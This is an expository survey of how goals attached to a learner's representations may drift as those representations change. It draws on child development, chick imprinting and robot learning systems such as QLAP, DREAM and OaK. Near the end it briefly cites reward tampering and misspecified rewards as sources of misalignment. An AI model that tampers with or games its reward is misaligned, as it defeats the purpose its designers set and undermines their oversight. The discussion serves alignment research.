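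Thomas and Johnson (2025), in *Karmiloff-Smith from Piaget to neuroconstructivism*, summarise the results by age. Four- and five-year-olds eventually managed the task by feel, moving a block over the bar, letting go and catching it until it stayed up. Six- and seven-year-olds believed that things balance at their middle, so they kept putting the weighted blocks back there and made more errors than the younger children. Performance recovered among eight- and nine-year-olds, who stopped to consider the weight first. One explained that "sometimes it's heavier on one side".

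The six-year-olds still wanted the blocks to stay up and could see when they fell, but they now interpreted the results differently. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder point out that when a block balances off-centre, one child may treat it as a success and another as evidence against a theory. A developer who saw only a falling success rate could mistake this change in interpretation for a lost goal. The pattern of errors helps to distinguish the two, because children with the middle theory fail on weighted blocks but balance even ones at the first attempt. In the same study, the goal did change for the two youngest of five toddlers, who soon began dropping the blocks to make a loud noise.

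A child's theory also affects which evidence they investigate. In *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning*, Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues (2012) used a hidden magnet to hold a lopsided block in place, either at its middle or at its true balancing point. They let children play with the block or a new toy. Children who thought blocks balance at their middle explored the block more when it rested at its true balancing point, and children who took weight into account explored it more when it rested at its middle. Younger children with no theory preferred the new toy in both cases. In follow-up experiments, children with a theory were more likely to cite the magnet when the block balanced where they didn't expect it to, and they revised their predictions only when there was no magnet to explain the result. The fruit robot could similarly dismiss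 its owner's corrections if it had another explanation for them, such as a faulty camera.

The stages are less clear-cut than this summary suggests. Bonawitz and colleagues included 95 six- and seven-year-olds in their first experiment but excluded another 35 whose beliefs they couldn't classify. Larsen, Venkadasalam and Ganea (2020), in *Prompting Children's Belief Revision About Balance Through Primary and Secondary Sources*, tested 102 five-year-olds and found that some held two theories at once, one for equal weights and one for unequal weights, one of which was wrong. Horst and colleagues (2005) compared children aged four, five, six and eight and found fairly steady improvement with no dip. This result is a reason not to expect a dip in every child, although averages by age can hide one if children go through it at different ages.

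### Redescription after success

Karmiloff-Smith came to attribute such dips to representational redescription. She set out the idea in a 1986 paper on how French-speaking children choose words such as "the", "a" and "my". Children began to choose correctly at four or five, later started to correct their own slips, and later still could explain their choices. She proposed that children first acquire knowledge they can use only to perform the task, then recode it in several rounds into more flexible forms that they can eventually put into words.

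On this account, redescription begins once performance is stable, whereas Piaget thought that conflict and contradiction drove development. If artificial agents behave similarly, good performance does not mean that a representation has stopped changing. An engineer who waits until the fruit robot sorts reliably before tying a goal to its variables may do so just before those variables change.

In another study, Karmiloff-Smith asked eight children aged four to six to draw a person with two heads. Seven of them laboriously drew two whole bodies, each with its own head, and kept starting again because they were dissatisfied. They apparently understood the request well enough to see that their drawings didn't meet it, but their routine for drawing a person didn't let them add a head separately. A child can therefore judge an outcome using concepts that don't yet guide the child's actions. Similarly,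 testing whether a robot recognises a well-sorted crate might not reveal how it will sort one.

Redescription still describes what children do more than it explains how they do it. Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up her original set of phases and levels, and Michael Thomas had difficulty building a computational model of the process. In these experiments, an adult also told the child the goal. An inborn drive has to become linked to its object without such instructions.

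### How a chick learns whom to follow

Newly hatched chicks, ducklings and goslings follow an adult, usually their mother, and soon learn to tell her from other birds. Biologists call this filial imprinting. *Back to basics*, an article on the origins of attachment theory, recounts how Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen saw young goslings follow the first moving object around them. The goslings already had the drive to follow but had to learn what to follow.

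Chicks can imprint on artificial objects. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed chicks either a rotating, illuminated red box or a similar blue cylinder, then let them choose between the two. The preference score is the percentage of a chick's approach activity directed towards the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. Fifteen minutes of exposure produced a preference that lasted at least two days. An hour produced a similar score, but the preference held up better when the chicks saw the other object the next day. In another experiment, researchers trained each chick on the object it had initially liked less, and the average score for that object rose from 39.8 to 73.0.

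Chicks also have preferences that don't come from experience with a particular object. After mild stimulation, such as handling, they prefer to approach a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the chicken's wild ancestor. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes how researchers took the stuffed fowl apart and showed chicks the pieces in different arrangements. Features of the head and neck attracted them, and later work narrowed this to the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. The inborn template is crude enough that chicks also approach a stuffed duck or polecat, even though polecats are predators.

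Lesion experiments help to distinguish the template from the learning. When researchers removed a region of the forebrain called the IMM, the chicks lost their learned preferences for boxes and cylinders, but their preferences for the stuffed fowl only weakened. These results led to a two-process theory, in which the template directs a chick's attention towards animals and the chick then learns the features of the animal it is watching. Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed a similar account of how human babies learn to recognise faces, calling the inborn process Conspec and the learning process Conlern.

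The learned category becomes much more precise than the template. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, chicks could tell it from another with similar plumage. They also seem to seek out the experience they need to build the category. After 15 minutes with a red or yellow stimulus, chicks pressed a pedal to see the other colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. A temporary preference for slight novelty could lead a chick to look at a real hen from several angles. Other experiments suggest that chicks group views they see in quick succession.

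The template therefore serves the same purpose as the labels on the apples. It only has to draw the chick's attention to its mother while the chick is learning, so it doesn't need to describe her. Whether this works depends on what is nearby at the time, and a chick that sees only a red box will attach to the box. People can partly correct such a mistake. Chicks that had imprinted on a green or blue ball came to prefer the other colour after long exposure to it, but later experiments found that the preference for the first object eventually returned.

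Even when a young bird sees the right object, it may learn more than one thing about it. Researchers showed ducklings an object whose two halves had either the same shape or different shapes. The ducklings later preferred new objects with the same relation between their halves, so they had learned more than the original shapes. Their training didn't determine whether they should follow only those shapes or any object with that relation. This ambiguity rarely matters to a duckling with a real mother, because her features occur together. It would matter in an environment where they occurred separately, as "yellow" and "line" did in Langosco and colleagues' test mazes.

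### Tying a drive to an unlabelled model

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, sees a similar problem in human motivation. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts from random settings and learns a world model during the person's life. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has genetically specified circuits and contains the innate reactions behind compassion, friendship and spite.

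The world model has no labels. When a person learns that a friend is in trouble, some pattern of activity in the cortex represents this, but the inborn circuits have no list of what each pattern means. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem. An earlier series of posts, *Intro to brain-like AGI safety*, uses imprinting in geese to illustrate one possible solution. In the comments, Byrnes calls this speculation and warns that human family bonds might have nothing in common with it.

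In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner makes the stronger claim that the genome can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes us afraid. Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a program that will find the concept "tree" in the finished network, because nobody knows where or how the network will encode it. Turner argues that the genome faces the same obstacle with a concept such as death. It can specify a circuit that responds to signals from the retina, because those arrive at predictable places.

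People blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain, yet still care about other people. Turner uses this to argue against the idea that concepts form in similar relative positions in everyone's brain, where an inborn circuit could find them. Turner put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 4 percent, raised it to 8 after a discussion, and then lowered it to 3. Turner also thinks that when someone's ontology changes, for example when they learn that animals are made of cells, no genetically specified routine detects the change and updates their values. If so, their love of dogs must survive the change by some other means.

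The imprinting experiments support the claim that inborn circuits respond to fairly simple sensory cues, since a polecat can satisfy the chick's template. But the chick learns to follow one particular hen, and its genes contain no description of her. A commenter on Turner's essay calls this "proxy matching", in which the inborn circuit only has to pick out roughly the right thing during a critical period, and the learned concept then takes over. Turner replies that imprinting relies on things the animal can sense directly, so the information was never inaccessible.

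Both descriptions fit the chick. The commenter's point is encouraging because it means a designer could tie a drive to a concept without knowing where in the network the concept will form. But as Turner points out in his reply, this works only if some detectable cue accompanies the concept during early learning. A robot could learn to value apples this way, but not fair-trade apples unless it can sense something that marks them.

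Another commenter argues that Turner overlooks signals from inside the body. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex. If the cortex learns partly by predicting the signals from those circuits, its concepts of food and danger are linked to those signals from the start. Turner agrees that the essay should have discussed this, but asks for evidence that such links extend to abstract concepts. Imprinting doesn't provide much evidence, because even the ducklings' "same" and "different" were relations between things they could see.

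*The heritability of human values* (2022) challenges Turner's wider theory of values using evidence from behaviour genetics. But people could inherit differences in values even if Turner is right. A gene that strengthened a simple inborn reward for company could affect how much someone later values friendship without acting directly on their learned concept of a friend.

### Keeping old concepts alongside new ones

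An agent in an ontological crisis has replaced its old world model, whereas people often seem to add a new model and keep the old one. A commenter who agrees with much of Turner's argument suggests that learners have many overlapping ontologies and use different ones in different situations. We rarely think of a friend as a collection of cells, because that is rarely useful. Larsen and colleagues' five-year-olds are a small example of understanding one task in two ways, because they had separate theories for equal and unequal weights.

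This could explain why someone still loves dogs after a biology lesson, since the concept "dog" is still available to them. An engineer could do the same by keeping the fruit robot's colour-blob model running alongside its newer model of objects. The original rule would keep its meaning, but the robot would still send green apples to the lime crate. The owner would still have to decide when to switch the goal to the better concept.

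Keeping old concepts doesn't always prevent something like an ontological crisis. Another commenter notes that people sometimes go through one, and suggests that they recover by working out which of their goals are more fundamental. That would help the fruit robot only if, besides the sorting rule, it already had the owner's underlying purpose, such as eating the ripe fruit first.

### What evolution had that a designer lacks

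The chick's crude template works because the large moving animal near a newly hatched chick is usually its mother. Natural selection had many generations to match the template to that setting. A household robot has no such evolutionary history in its owner's kitchen. Turner notes that people can't run many similar advanced AIs and select the ones that have good effects on the world. Developers can train many small robots in simulation, but to score the results they need a measure of the purpose they are trying to convey.

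Human drives also show that a lasting attachment can fail to serve its original function. Sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction, yet people use contraception and are aroused by pictures. A designer who wanted reproduction would count this as a failure, even though we may see nothing wrong with it. The fruit robot's owner could be in the same position if the robot spent years reliably choosing fruit that looked ripe but sometimes wasn't.

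## Experiments with robots that build their own state spaces

Since the 1980s, researchers have built programs and robots that make their own state variables. They mostly wanted faster and more independent learning, and they didn't set out to preserve a human goal while the variables changed. But their experiments show where a person could have attached a goal, and which goals the new variables couldn't express.

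### A variable for something out of sight

In *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning*, Drescher (1987) proposed the schema mechanism, a program that would develop somewhat as Piaget thought infants do, and reported a partial version of it. His later book, *Made-Up Minds* (1991), is about the same program. The program controls a simulated hand and eye in a small artificial world. At the start, each of its state variables, or "items", represents a single momentary sensation, such as a touch on the hand or something visible in one spot.

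The program learns schemas, which are rules with a context, an action and a result. For example, if something is visible straight ahead, reaching forward produces a touch. Such rules are hard to find because reaching forward usually touches nothing. The program therefore starts by detecting that touches are somewhat more common after reaching than at other times, and then searches for conditions that make the result reliable.

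Sometimes no existing item predicts when a schema will succeed. Suppose the eye has turned away from an object that is still within reach. Reaching still works, and if it worked a moment ago it will probably work again, but no current sensation predicts this. The program then creates a new item for whatever hidden condition makes the schema succeed. Drescher stresses that this item isn't a logical combination of the old ones. It comes to mean roughly that an object is there, whether or not the program can see it. With items like this, the program reproduced several early steps in an infant's discovery that objects continue to exist out of sight.

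Nobody gave the program a task to do for them. Drescher judged it by comparing its progress with Piaget's stages, so the human standard was not part of the program. An owner who wanted to attach a goal to the new item would have to accept what the item means, which is that reaching to a certain place would produce a touch, whether the object there is an apple or a lime.

### Working out what the sensors are

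The schema mechanism began with sensations whose meaning its designer had fixed. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, asked what a learner could do without such fixed meanings. Their simulated robot had 29 sensors and two motors, one for each tread. The learning program received 29 unlabelled numbers and could send two numbers back. Of the sensors, 24 measured distance in different directions, one measured battery voltage and four formed a compass. One of the distance sensors was broken and always gave the same reading.

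The program drove the robot around at random for five minutes and compared every pair of sensors. It measured how much their readings differed at each moment and in overall spread. Two sensors counted as similar if, on both measures, they differed by less than twice the difference between either one and its closest match. Sensors on opposite sides of the robot face different walls, so they failed this test, but the program also linked sensors through chains of similar neighbours. This put all 23 working distance sensors into one group and left the broken sensor, the battery and the four compass readings on their own.

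Next, the program arranged the sensors so that similar ones were close together. Two dimensions were enough, and the sensors formed a ring with a gap where the broken one should have been. With this layout, the program could detect movement as a pattern of readings shifting around the ring. It tried 32 combinations of motor signals, found the main patterns of movement they caused, and identified two basic actions, turning and advancing.

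The program then searched for quantities that it could both predict and control, such as the distance to a nearby wall. For each one, it built control laws to bring the quantity to a target value and others to hold it steady while the robot moved. Finally, it labelled each distinct set of sensor readings recorded when one of these behaviours ended. In one demonstration, the program turned 29 unexplained numbers into a small map of places and ways of moving between them. A tour of a room produced 12 of these labelled sets, or "views", and the program recognised a corner when the robot came back to it.

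Pierce and Kuipers gave the program no task beyond prediction and navigation. During the tour, a person chose which behaviour the robot performed next. That person could also have asked it to return to the sixth view. But a charging mat halfway along a plain wall would have had no view of its own, because nothing there would end a behaviour.

The variables also depended on the shape of the room. In a circular room, the program still identified turning and advancing but found no quantity that it could reliably control. A robot moving alongside a straight wall stays the same distance from it for many steps, but beside a curved wall the distance soon changes. An instruction to keep half a metre from the wall could therefore have referred to a variable in the rectangular room but not in the round one. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, a later paper by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues,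 calls the 1997 problem "very restricted" and describes work towards a more general solution on physical robots.

### Splitting a variable where something changes

In *Autonomous Learning of High-Level States and Actions in Continuous Environments*, Mugan and Kuipers gave their program, QLAP, more to begin with. QLAP controls a simulated arm at a table with a block on it. Software supplies it with continuous variables, such as the position of the hand and the distance between the hand and the block, and QLAP must determine which differences in these variables matter.

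It does this with landmarks, which are points that divide a variable's range into intervals. At first, a position has no landmarks, so every position counts as the same. A force has one landmark at zero, and QLAP can tell whether each variable is rising, falling or steady. An event is a change from one of these coarse values to another. After 20,000 timesteps of random movement, QLAP also begins to practise what it has learned. The procedure works as follows:

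1. Convert each reading into a coarse value, using the landmarks found so far.
2. Count how often each event soon follows each other event. If event A raises the chance of event B by more than 0.05, create a model that predicts B after A.
3. Add other variables to the model as conditions, one at a time, if they make it more reliable. The experiments allowed at most two.
4. Search each variable for the point that best separates the occasions when the model was right from those when it was wrong. If the separation is good enough, put a landmark there.
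5. When a model is right more than 75 percent of the time under some condition, turn it into a plan for making B happen.
6. Practise the actions that are improving, and return to step 1 with the finer description.

One of QLAP's first models was that a positive force makes the hand move right. This model often failed, because the simulated hand needs a force of at least 300 units to move. To see how step 4 deals with this, suppose the hand stayed still after pushes of 50, 120, 180, 240 and 290 units and moved after pushes of 310, 350, 400, 450 and 490. Before any split, the uncertainty about the outcome is one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. A split at 200 leaves three failures on one side, and two failures and five successes on the other, so the average uncertainty falls to about 0.60 bits. A split at 300 removes all the uncertainty, so QLAP puts the landmark there.

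QLAP did find a landmark at 300, but the improved model still failed when the hand was already as far right as it could go. QLAP then added the position of the hand as a condition and found landmarks at the ends of its range. The finished model gave these probabilities:

| Position of the hand | Chance that it soon moves right after a force above 300 |
|---|---|
| At the left limit | 0.98 |
| Between the limits | 0.97 |
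| At the right limit | 0.04 |

Some events have no known event before them, so QLAP has a second way of finding landmarks. It checks whether a variable tends to have a particular value just before the event. For example, the block started moving when the gap between it and the hand reached zero. QLAP put a landmark at zero, which gave it a value we would call contact.

Mugan and Kuipers let QLAP explore for 250,000 timesteps, about three and a half hours of simulated time, without telling it how they would test it. They then tested it on pushing the block in a given direction, knocking it to the floor and picking it up. They also trained conventional reinforcement learners on these tasks for the same length of time. The better of these learners beat QLAP at pushing the block. When the scene also contained two floating objects that the arm couldn't touch, the conventional learner got much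 worse, and QLAP outperformed it on the two harder tasks. In a simpler version of the pushing task, a basic learner did much better with QLAP's landmarks than with randomly placed ones, which suggests that the landmarks captured something useful about the scene.

The goals in these tests all used variables that the designers had supplied. One such variable becomes true when the block hits the floor. Mugan and Kuipers explicitly assume that any goal an outside observer might want already has an input variable. Under this assumption, QLAP's changes to its representation are harmless. A new landmark only splits an interval, so any goal about the old interval now covers the two new parts and the point between them.

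A goal is harder to state when it depends on a boundary the robot hasn't learned. Nothing happens to a block as it crosses the middle of the table, so QLAP wouldn't put a landmark there, and its learned values can't express "keep the block in the left half". The fruit robot would have the same difficulty with ripeness. If it could measure firmness, it might put a landmark at the firmness where fruit starts to slip from its grip, but its owner cares about the firmness where fruit starts to taste good.

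### Symbols that come from skills

In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2018) explain why a robot's vocabulary would leave out such a boundary. They start with a robot that already has a set of skills and ask which facts about the world it needs to plan with them.

Let I(a) be the set of states in which skill a can start, and E(a) the set of states in which it can end. In the simplest case, a skill ends somewhere in E(a) wherever it began. The robot can then be sure of performing skill b after skill a exactly when every state in E(a) is also in I(b), written

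E(a) ⊆ I(b)

To check a longer plan, the robot repeats this test for each pair of neighbouring skills. It only needs to know which of these sets contain a given state, so the sets can serve as its symbols. Konidaris and colleagues prove that such symbols are necessary and sufficient for planning with the given skills. For skills with uncertain results, they replace the sets with probability distributions. They also had a physical robot learn symbols from three-dimensional camera data, map locations and joint angles, then use them to plan a task that involved moving around and handling objects.

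Suppose the fruit robot has three skills: pick up the nearest piece of fruit, drop it in the left crate and drop it in the right crate. Picking can start when the gripper is empty and fruit is in front of it, and it ends with the gripper full. Dropping starts with the gripper full and ends with the gripper empty and the fruit in the crate. These conditions give the robot symbols for the state of its gripper and the contents of the crates. None of these symbols represents ripeness, because each skill works equally well on ripe and unripe fruit.

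Now the owner asks for the next piece in the left crate to be ripe. Let G be the set of states that satisfy this request. For a plan to be safe, its last skill must always end inside G. Dropping fruit on the left can leave either ripe or unripe fruit there, so the robot can't guarantee any plan. If 60 percent of the fruit is ripe and the robot picks without regard to ripeness, dropping a piece on the left will succeed 60 percent of the time. Putting a few pieces in the right crate first doesn't improve the odds. The camera may show ripeness clearly, but the symbols the robot plans with don't include it.

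A new skill could fix this. If the robot learned to pull out stems, and this worked only on ripe fruit, the states in which it could start pulling would give it a symbol that includes ripeness, which the owner could use in a request. But if the robot kept practising until it could pull the stem out of any fruit, its skills would no longer depend on ripeness. If it then rebuilt its vocabulary from those skills, the symbol would disappear and the owner's request would become undefined.

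A designer can prevent this by adding the goal to the list of skills, as an imaginary skill that can start only in states where the goal holds. The vocabulary then has to distinguish those states from all others. Someone still has to describe the goal in terms of the robot's sensors before the robot discards the distinction. The approach also assumes that the robot's skills are already given. Doncieux and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method for building abstractions, which was tested on real robots and started from a fixed set of known actions.

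### DREAM's robots and what an engineer can read in them

The DREAM project aimed to build robots that could learn both states and actions. In its main experiment on states, a robot arm had to touch a button on a table. The designers set the reward, which was 1 for touching the button, −1 when the gripper left the camera's view and 0 otherwise. The robot moved at random while a neural network learned to compress the camera images into state variables.

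Doncieux and colleagues divided these variables into two parts and trained each part differently. The network had to use one part to infer which action the robot had taken between two images, and the other to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. The first kind of training picks out the robot's hand but not the button, because the robot's actions don't move the button. A robot that built its variables only from what it could control would therefore leave out the button it had to touch. Training on reward alone teaches the network only to detect whether the hand is already at the button.

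The researchers then trained a policy in simulation with several kinds of state. They also measured how closely the learned variables tracked the true positions of the hand and the button, where 1 is a perfect score. The table shows these scores averaged over each object's coordinates.

| What the policy received | Tracking of hand | Tracking of button | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
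| True positions | 1 | 1 | 4.92 |
| DREAM's two-part state | 0.81 | 0.58 | 4.90 |
| State trained only to reconstruct images | 0.61 | 0.54 | 4.84 |
| Raw images | – | – | 4.78 |
| Output of an untrained network | 0.46 | 0.78 | 2.17 |

The top four rewards are within each other's margins of error, so DREAM's state didn't clearly improve the final result, though it helped the robot learn faster than the image-only state. Surprisingly, the untrained network had the best button score but earned the least reward, while DREAM's state earned almost the maximum with a button score of only 0.58. The score may not capture information spread across many variables, and the image-only network needed more than ten variables to encode the button's two coordinates properly.

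Doncieux and colleagues argue that explicit state spaces make a robot more transparent, because an analysis of them "directly tells what the robot perceives" and what it can do. They give this as a reason for their design but don't test whether people can inspect the robot more easily. In the button experiment, an engineer could have found the hand in the learned variables fairly easily but would have had more trouble finding the button, which the task was about. The project repeated the measurements on a real Baxter robot and got an average score of 0.82, but the button stayed in one place, so that score covers only the hand.

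Another experiment supports the claim better. A Baxter robot learned to put pucks into baskets, and its memory formed units that became active in particular kinds of situation. The researchers plotted this activity against the puck's position. One unit was active when the puck was within the arm's reach, and another when it was out of reach. A third was active when the puck was on the wrong side and the robot needed to change hands. An engineer could attach an instruction to units like these, although the researchers supplied their names. The plots are easy to read partly because each has only two dimensions.

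The robots also learned what they could do with objects. A Baxter and a PR2 pushed things around on a toy workbench and built a map of which parts of the scene would move, which started to make sense after about 50 pushes. Lifting and pressing buttons produced different maps, so here too the categories depended on the skills. For throwing, a search in simulation found about 14,500 throws that landed in different places, compared with about 1,100 from random search. In 50 trials on a real robot, only 8 throws needed correcting, and each of those succeeded after one adjustment. However, the designers had decided in advance to distinguish throws by where they landed.

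### Predicates that come with names

Recent systems get many of their candidate concepts from large models trained on human text and pictures. These concepts are predicates, which are properties or relations that are either true or false of particular objects, such as "on" in "the cup is on the table".

In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), Athalye, Kumar and colleagues give a robot a set of skills and a few short demonstrations recorded as images. A vision-language model proposes many predicates and evaluates from the images whether each one holds. A second algorithm selects a small subset that is enough to model how the skills change the world, and the robot plans with that subset. In simulation and on real robots, the method handled new goals and tasks much longer than those demonstrated. *VisualPredicator*, by Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025), lets an agent invent predicates while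 it acts and writes each one as a short piece of code that can query a vision-language model. *SkillWrapper*, by Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), continues the work on deriving symbols from skills. It uses vision-language models and ordinary camera images to learn readable descriptions of when a robot's existing skills will work and what they will do.

These systems ease one of the older difficulties. A vision-language model can propose "ripe" even if none of the robot's skills depends on ripeness, and the owner can understand the word. But the selection step may still discard the predicate if it doesn't help to model the demonstrations. In the earlier *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (2023), Silver, Chitnis and colleagues avoid this problem for the goal itself by supplying the predicates that describe it and letting the robot invent only the others. As with QLAP, the person's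 objective stays connected to the robot's state representation because the designer fixed that part of the vocabulary.

The names also bring a new risk. Drescher's invented item got its meaning from what happened when the program reached for something, whereas "ripe" in the newer systems depends on how a vision-language model judges a picture. If an engineer replaces that model with a newer one, the predicate may apply to different fruit, even though its name and every plan that uses it look the same.

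### What the tests leave out

*Physical AI* finds that researchers have typically shown developmental mechanisms separately and over short periods. This fits DREAM well, since the project studied buttons, toy cars, throws and pucks in different experiments, and Doncieux and colleagues hadn't yet built the part that would choose which learning process to run. The finding fits the two older simulations less well, because Pierce and Kuipers's program used the results of each stage in the next, and QLAP learned its states and actions together in one continuous run. But both runs were short and took place in very simple worlds.

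*Physical AI* also recommends that future tests measure, among other things, how well a robot retains and recombines its skills, how it adapts to changes in its body, and how much effort its teachers must make. It doesn't recommend testing whether an instruction given early on still refers to the same outcome after the robot has changed its representation.

Mugan and Kuipers evaluated QLAP by saving a copy of the agent every 10,000 timesteps and testing each copy on the same three tasks, so the goals stayed fixed while the agent's representation changed. Performance improved with time. But the designers had supplied the variables used in those goals, and QLAP could only divide them more finely. A harder test would define the goal in terms of something the agent had built for itself, such as one of Pierce and Kuipers's views or a symbol that depends on a skill, and then let the agent go on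 learning.

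## Experiments with learning agents that set their own subtasks

An agent can use the features it builds as goals. For example, a robot that has learned to detect a full gripper can practise filling it, and one that can recognise a doorway can practise going there. Researchers call such a goal a subtask and its learned solution an option, which consists of a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. Options let an agent plan in large steps, such as "fetch an apple", instead of thousands of motor commands. Because the agent sets these goals itself, it needs some way to keep them in line with the reward the designer chose.

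### Subtasks that keep the original reward

Many older methods for finding options ignored the original task's reward. An agent might pick a bottleneck, such as a doorway, and learn the shortest path to it, regardless of any reward lost on the way. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) proposed that a subtask should keep the original reward and add a bonus for one feature when the option stops.

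Their agent describes a state s by features x₁(s), x₂(s) and so on, and estimates future reward as a weighted sum of them:

v̂(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

The weight wᵢ is the agent's current estimate of what feature i contributes. In the subtask for feature i, a larger number w̄ᵢ, called the bonus weight, replaces it. The value of stopping in state s is then

zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The agent looks for the option that maximises the expected value of

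R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᴷ⁻¹R_K + γᴷ⁻¹zᵢ(S_K)

where K is the step at which it stops. It stops once zᵢ is at least as large as the value it expects from carrying on.

Suppose the fruit robot has one feature for holding an apple, with weight 0.2, and another for having bruised it, with weight −0.5. In the subtask of holding an apple, the bonus weight is 1. Stopping with a sound apple is worth 1, and stopping with a bruised one is worth 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.5. The bruise lowers the value by 0.5, as it does in the main task. If γ is 0.99 and there are no other rewards, the robot will take up to 68 extra steps to avoid the bruise. With a bonus weight of 10, the two values become 10 and 9.5, and the robot will take only up to 5 extra steps, because the penalty is the same but each step of delay discounts a larger bonus.

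Sutton and colleagues show the same effect in a grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets 1 point for reaching a goal in the other. A field lies between the start and the hallway, and the agent loses 1 point for every step in it. The best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted return is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843. Any route through the field has a negative return, even with only one step in it, because the penalty comes before the goal's reward and is discounted less.

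The subtask is to reach the hallway. An agent that ignores the reward learns the shortest path, straight through the field. With a bonus weight of 1, the agent learns to go around the field, which takes 12 steps and has a discounted value of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. This detour is the first part of the best route to the goal. When Sutton and colleagues raised the bonus weight to 100, the agent went back to the shortest path. Delaying a bonus of that size by one step reduces its value by about 0.9 points, nearly as much as the penalty for a step in the field. The solution to a subtask therefore reflects the reward only if the bonus is on a similar scale.

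A bad option doesn't necessarily lead to bad behaviour, because the agent doesn't have to use it. In each state, the planner compares the predicted results of every action and option and takes the best. In the two-room grid, it eventually found the optimal policy even when the only option was the path through the field, though planning was slower than with no options at all. This safeguard depends on accurate models of the options, which the planner had in this test. If its model left out the penalties, the planner could choose the shorter path.

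### How the method compares with its rivals

The main comparison uses a larger grid with four rooms and four hallways. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9. Sutton and colleagues produced four options with each of four methods, then ran the same planner on each set of options.

| Method | What each option maximises | Planning speed |
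|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting subtasks | The original reward plus a bonus for one hallway | Fastest |
| Shortest paths | Speed in reaching one hallway | Second |
| Eigenoptions | Movement along a direction computed from the layout of the grid | Third |
| Option-critic | The original reward, with no separate subtask | Slowest |

The option-critic result shows that keeping the original reward isn't enough. The agent reached the goal reliably but learned accurate values only for the states it usually visited, and planning required accurate values for all states. Without separate bonuses, its options also rarely became four different, useful skills. Planning with single actions and no options started slowly but ended slightly ahead of every other method. Sutton and colleagues suggest that this final lead may not mean much, because the comparison used the planner's own value estimates, some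 of which exceeded the highest possible value.

In these experiments every grid cell had its own feature, and the researchers chose the hallway features for the agent to pursue. The method covers how to pursue a feature while still accounting for the reward. It takes features as given, whether they come from an expert or from inside a neural network, so it doesn't address which features an agent should build or what happens when they change.

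A changing feature could cause trouble through its bonus weight, which reflects the highest value the feature has had. Suppose the fruit robot's feature for holding an apple gradually becomes one for holding anything red. Experience will correct the ordinary weight, since red toys earn no reward. But the bonus weight will still reflect what apples were worth, so the robot may keep practising with toys until something resets that weight. The planner should make little use of the new skill, so the main harm is wasted practice.

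### OaK, an agent that builds its own features

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, has a larger plan that includes the missing step. It is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the summary of a talk, every part of the agent keeps learning throughout its life, and the agent continually creates new abstractions. MIT CSAIL lists the five steps in plain words:

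1. Create a new feature.
2. Pose the subtask of achieving that feature.
3. Learn to solve the subtask.
4. Learn a model of what the solution does.
5. Plan with the model.

The fruit robot might create a feature for a visible stem, practise turning fruit until the stem shows, learn how long this takes, and then use this skill in its plans. Later features could build on this one. No person chooses the subtasks, and the owner can express their wishes only through the reward.

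Nobody has built the whole system. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports Sutton saying that neural networks can't yet learn continually without losing old knowledge or the ability to learn. He gave this as the main reason he had no large-scale example to show. He also said researchers need a way to generate new features from existing ones.

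In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton outlines a remedy for forgetting. Each weight in the network gets its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves after a new example. Most weights would barely move. A second technique, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training tests whether they are useful. Small step sizes might also help someone who has attached a goal to an existing feature, because the feature would change less. But the agent adjusts the step sizes to learn better, so it won't necessarily protect a feature whose meaning matters only to that person.

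The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that Sutton and Khurram Javed left John Carmack's startup, Keen Technologies, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns on 20 watts of power, which Javed told Sequoia Capital is impossible with current technology. Sutton said the biggest ambition is a mind that keeps changing but stays coherent, instead of "drifting off into crazy land".

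In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton described knowledge to Patel as claims about the agent's stream of experience, which the agent can test against what happens next. Such tests would reveal a mistaken belief about how long it takes to find a stem, but they wouldn't reveal that a feature had come to stand for something else as long as the agent's predictions stayed accurate.

### Whether a fixed reward settles the matter

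Sutton told Patel that in reinforcement learning "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward". Like any goal about percepts, this one still applies when the agent changes how it represents the world, and the agent can also learn from the reward how valuable each new feature is.

The old objection that the reward is only a proxy for what people want still applies. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, include badly specified rewards and reward tampering among the sources of misalignment. Reward-respecting subtasks inherit these faults. If the owner's reward penalises bruised fruit but not a scratched table, every option the robot learns will avoid bruising the fruit but ignore scratches to the table.

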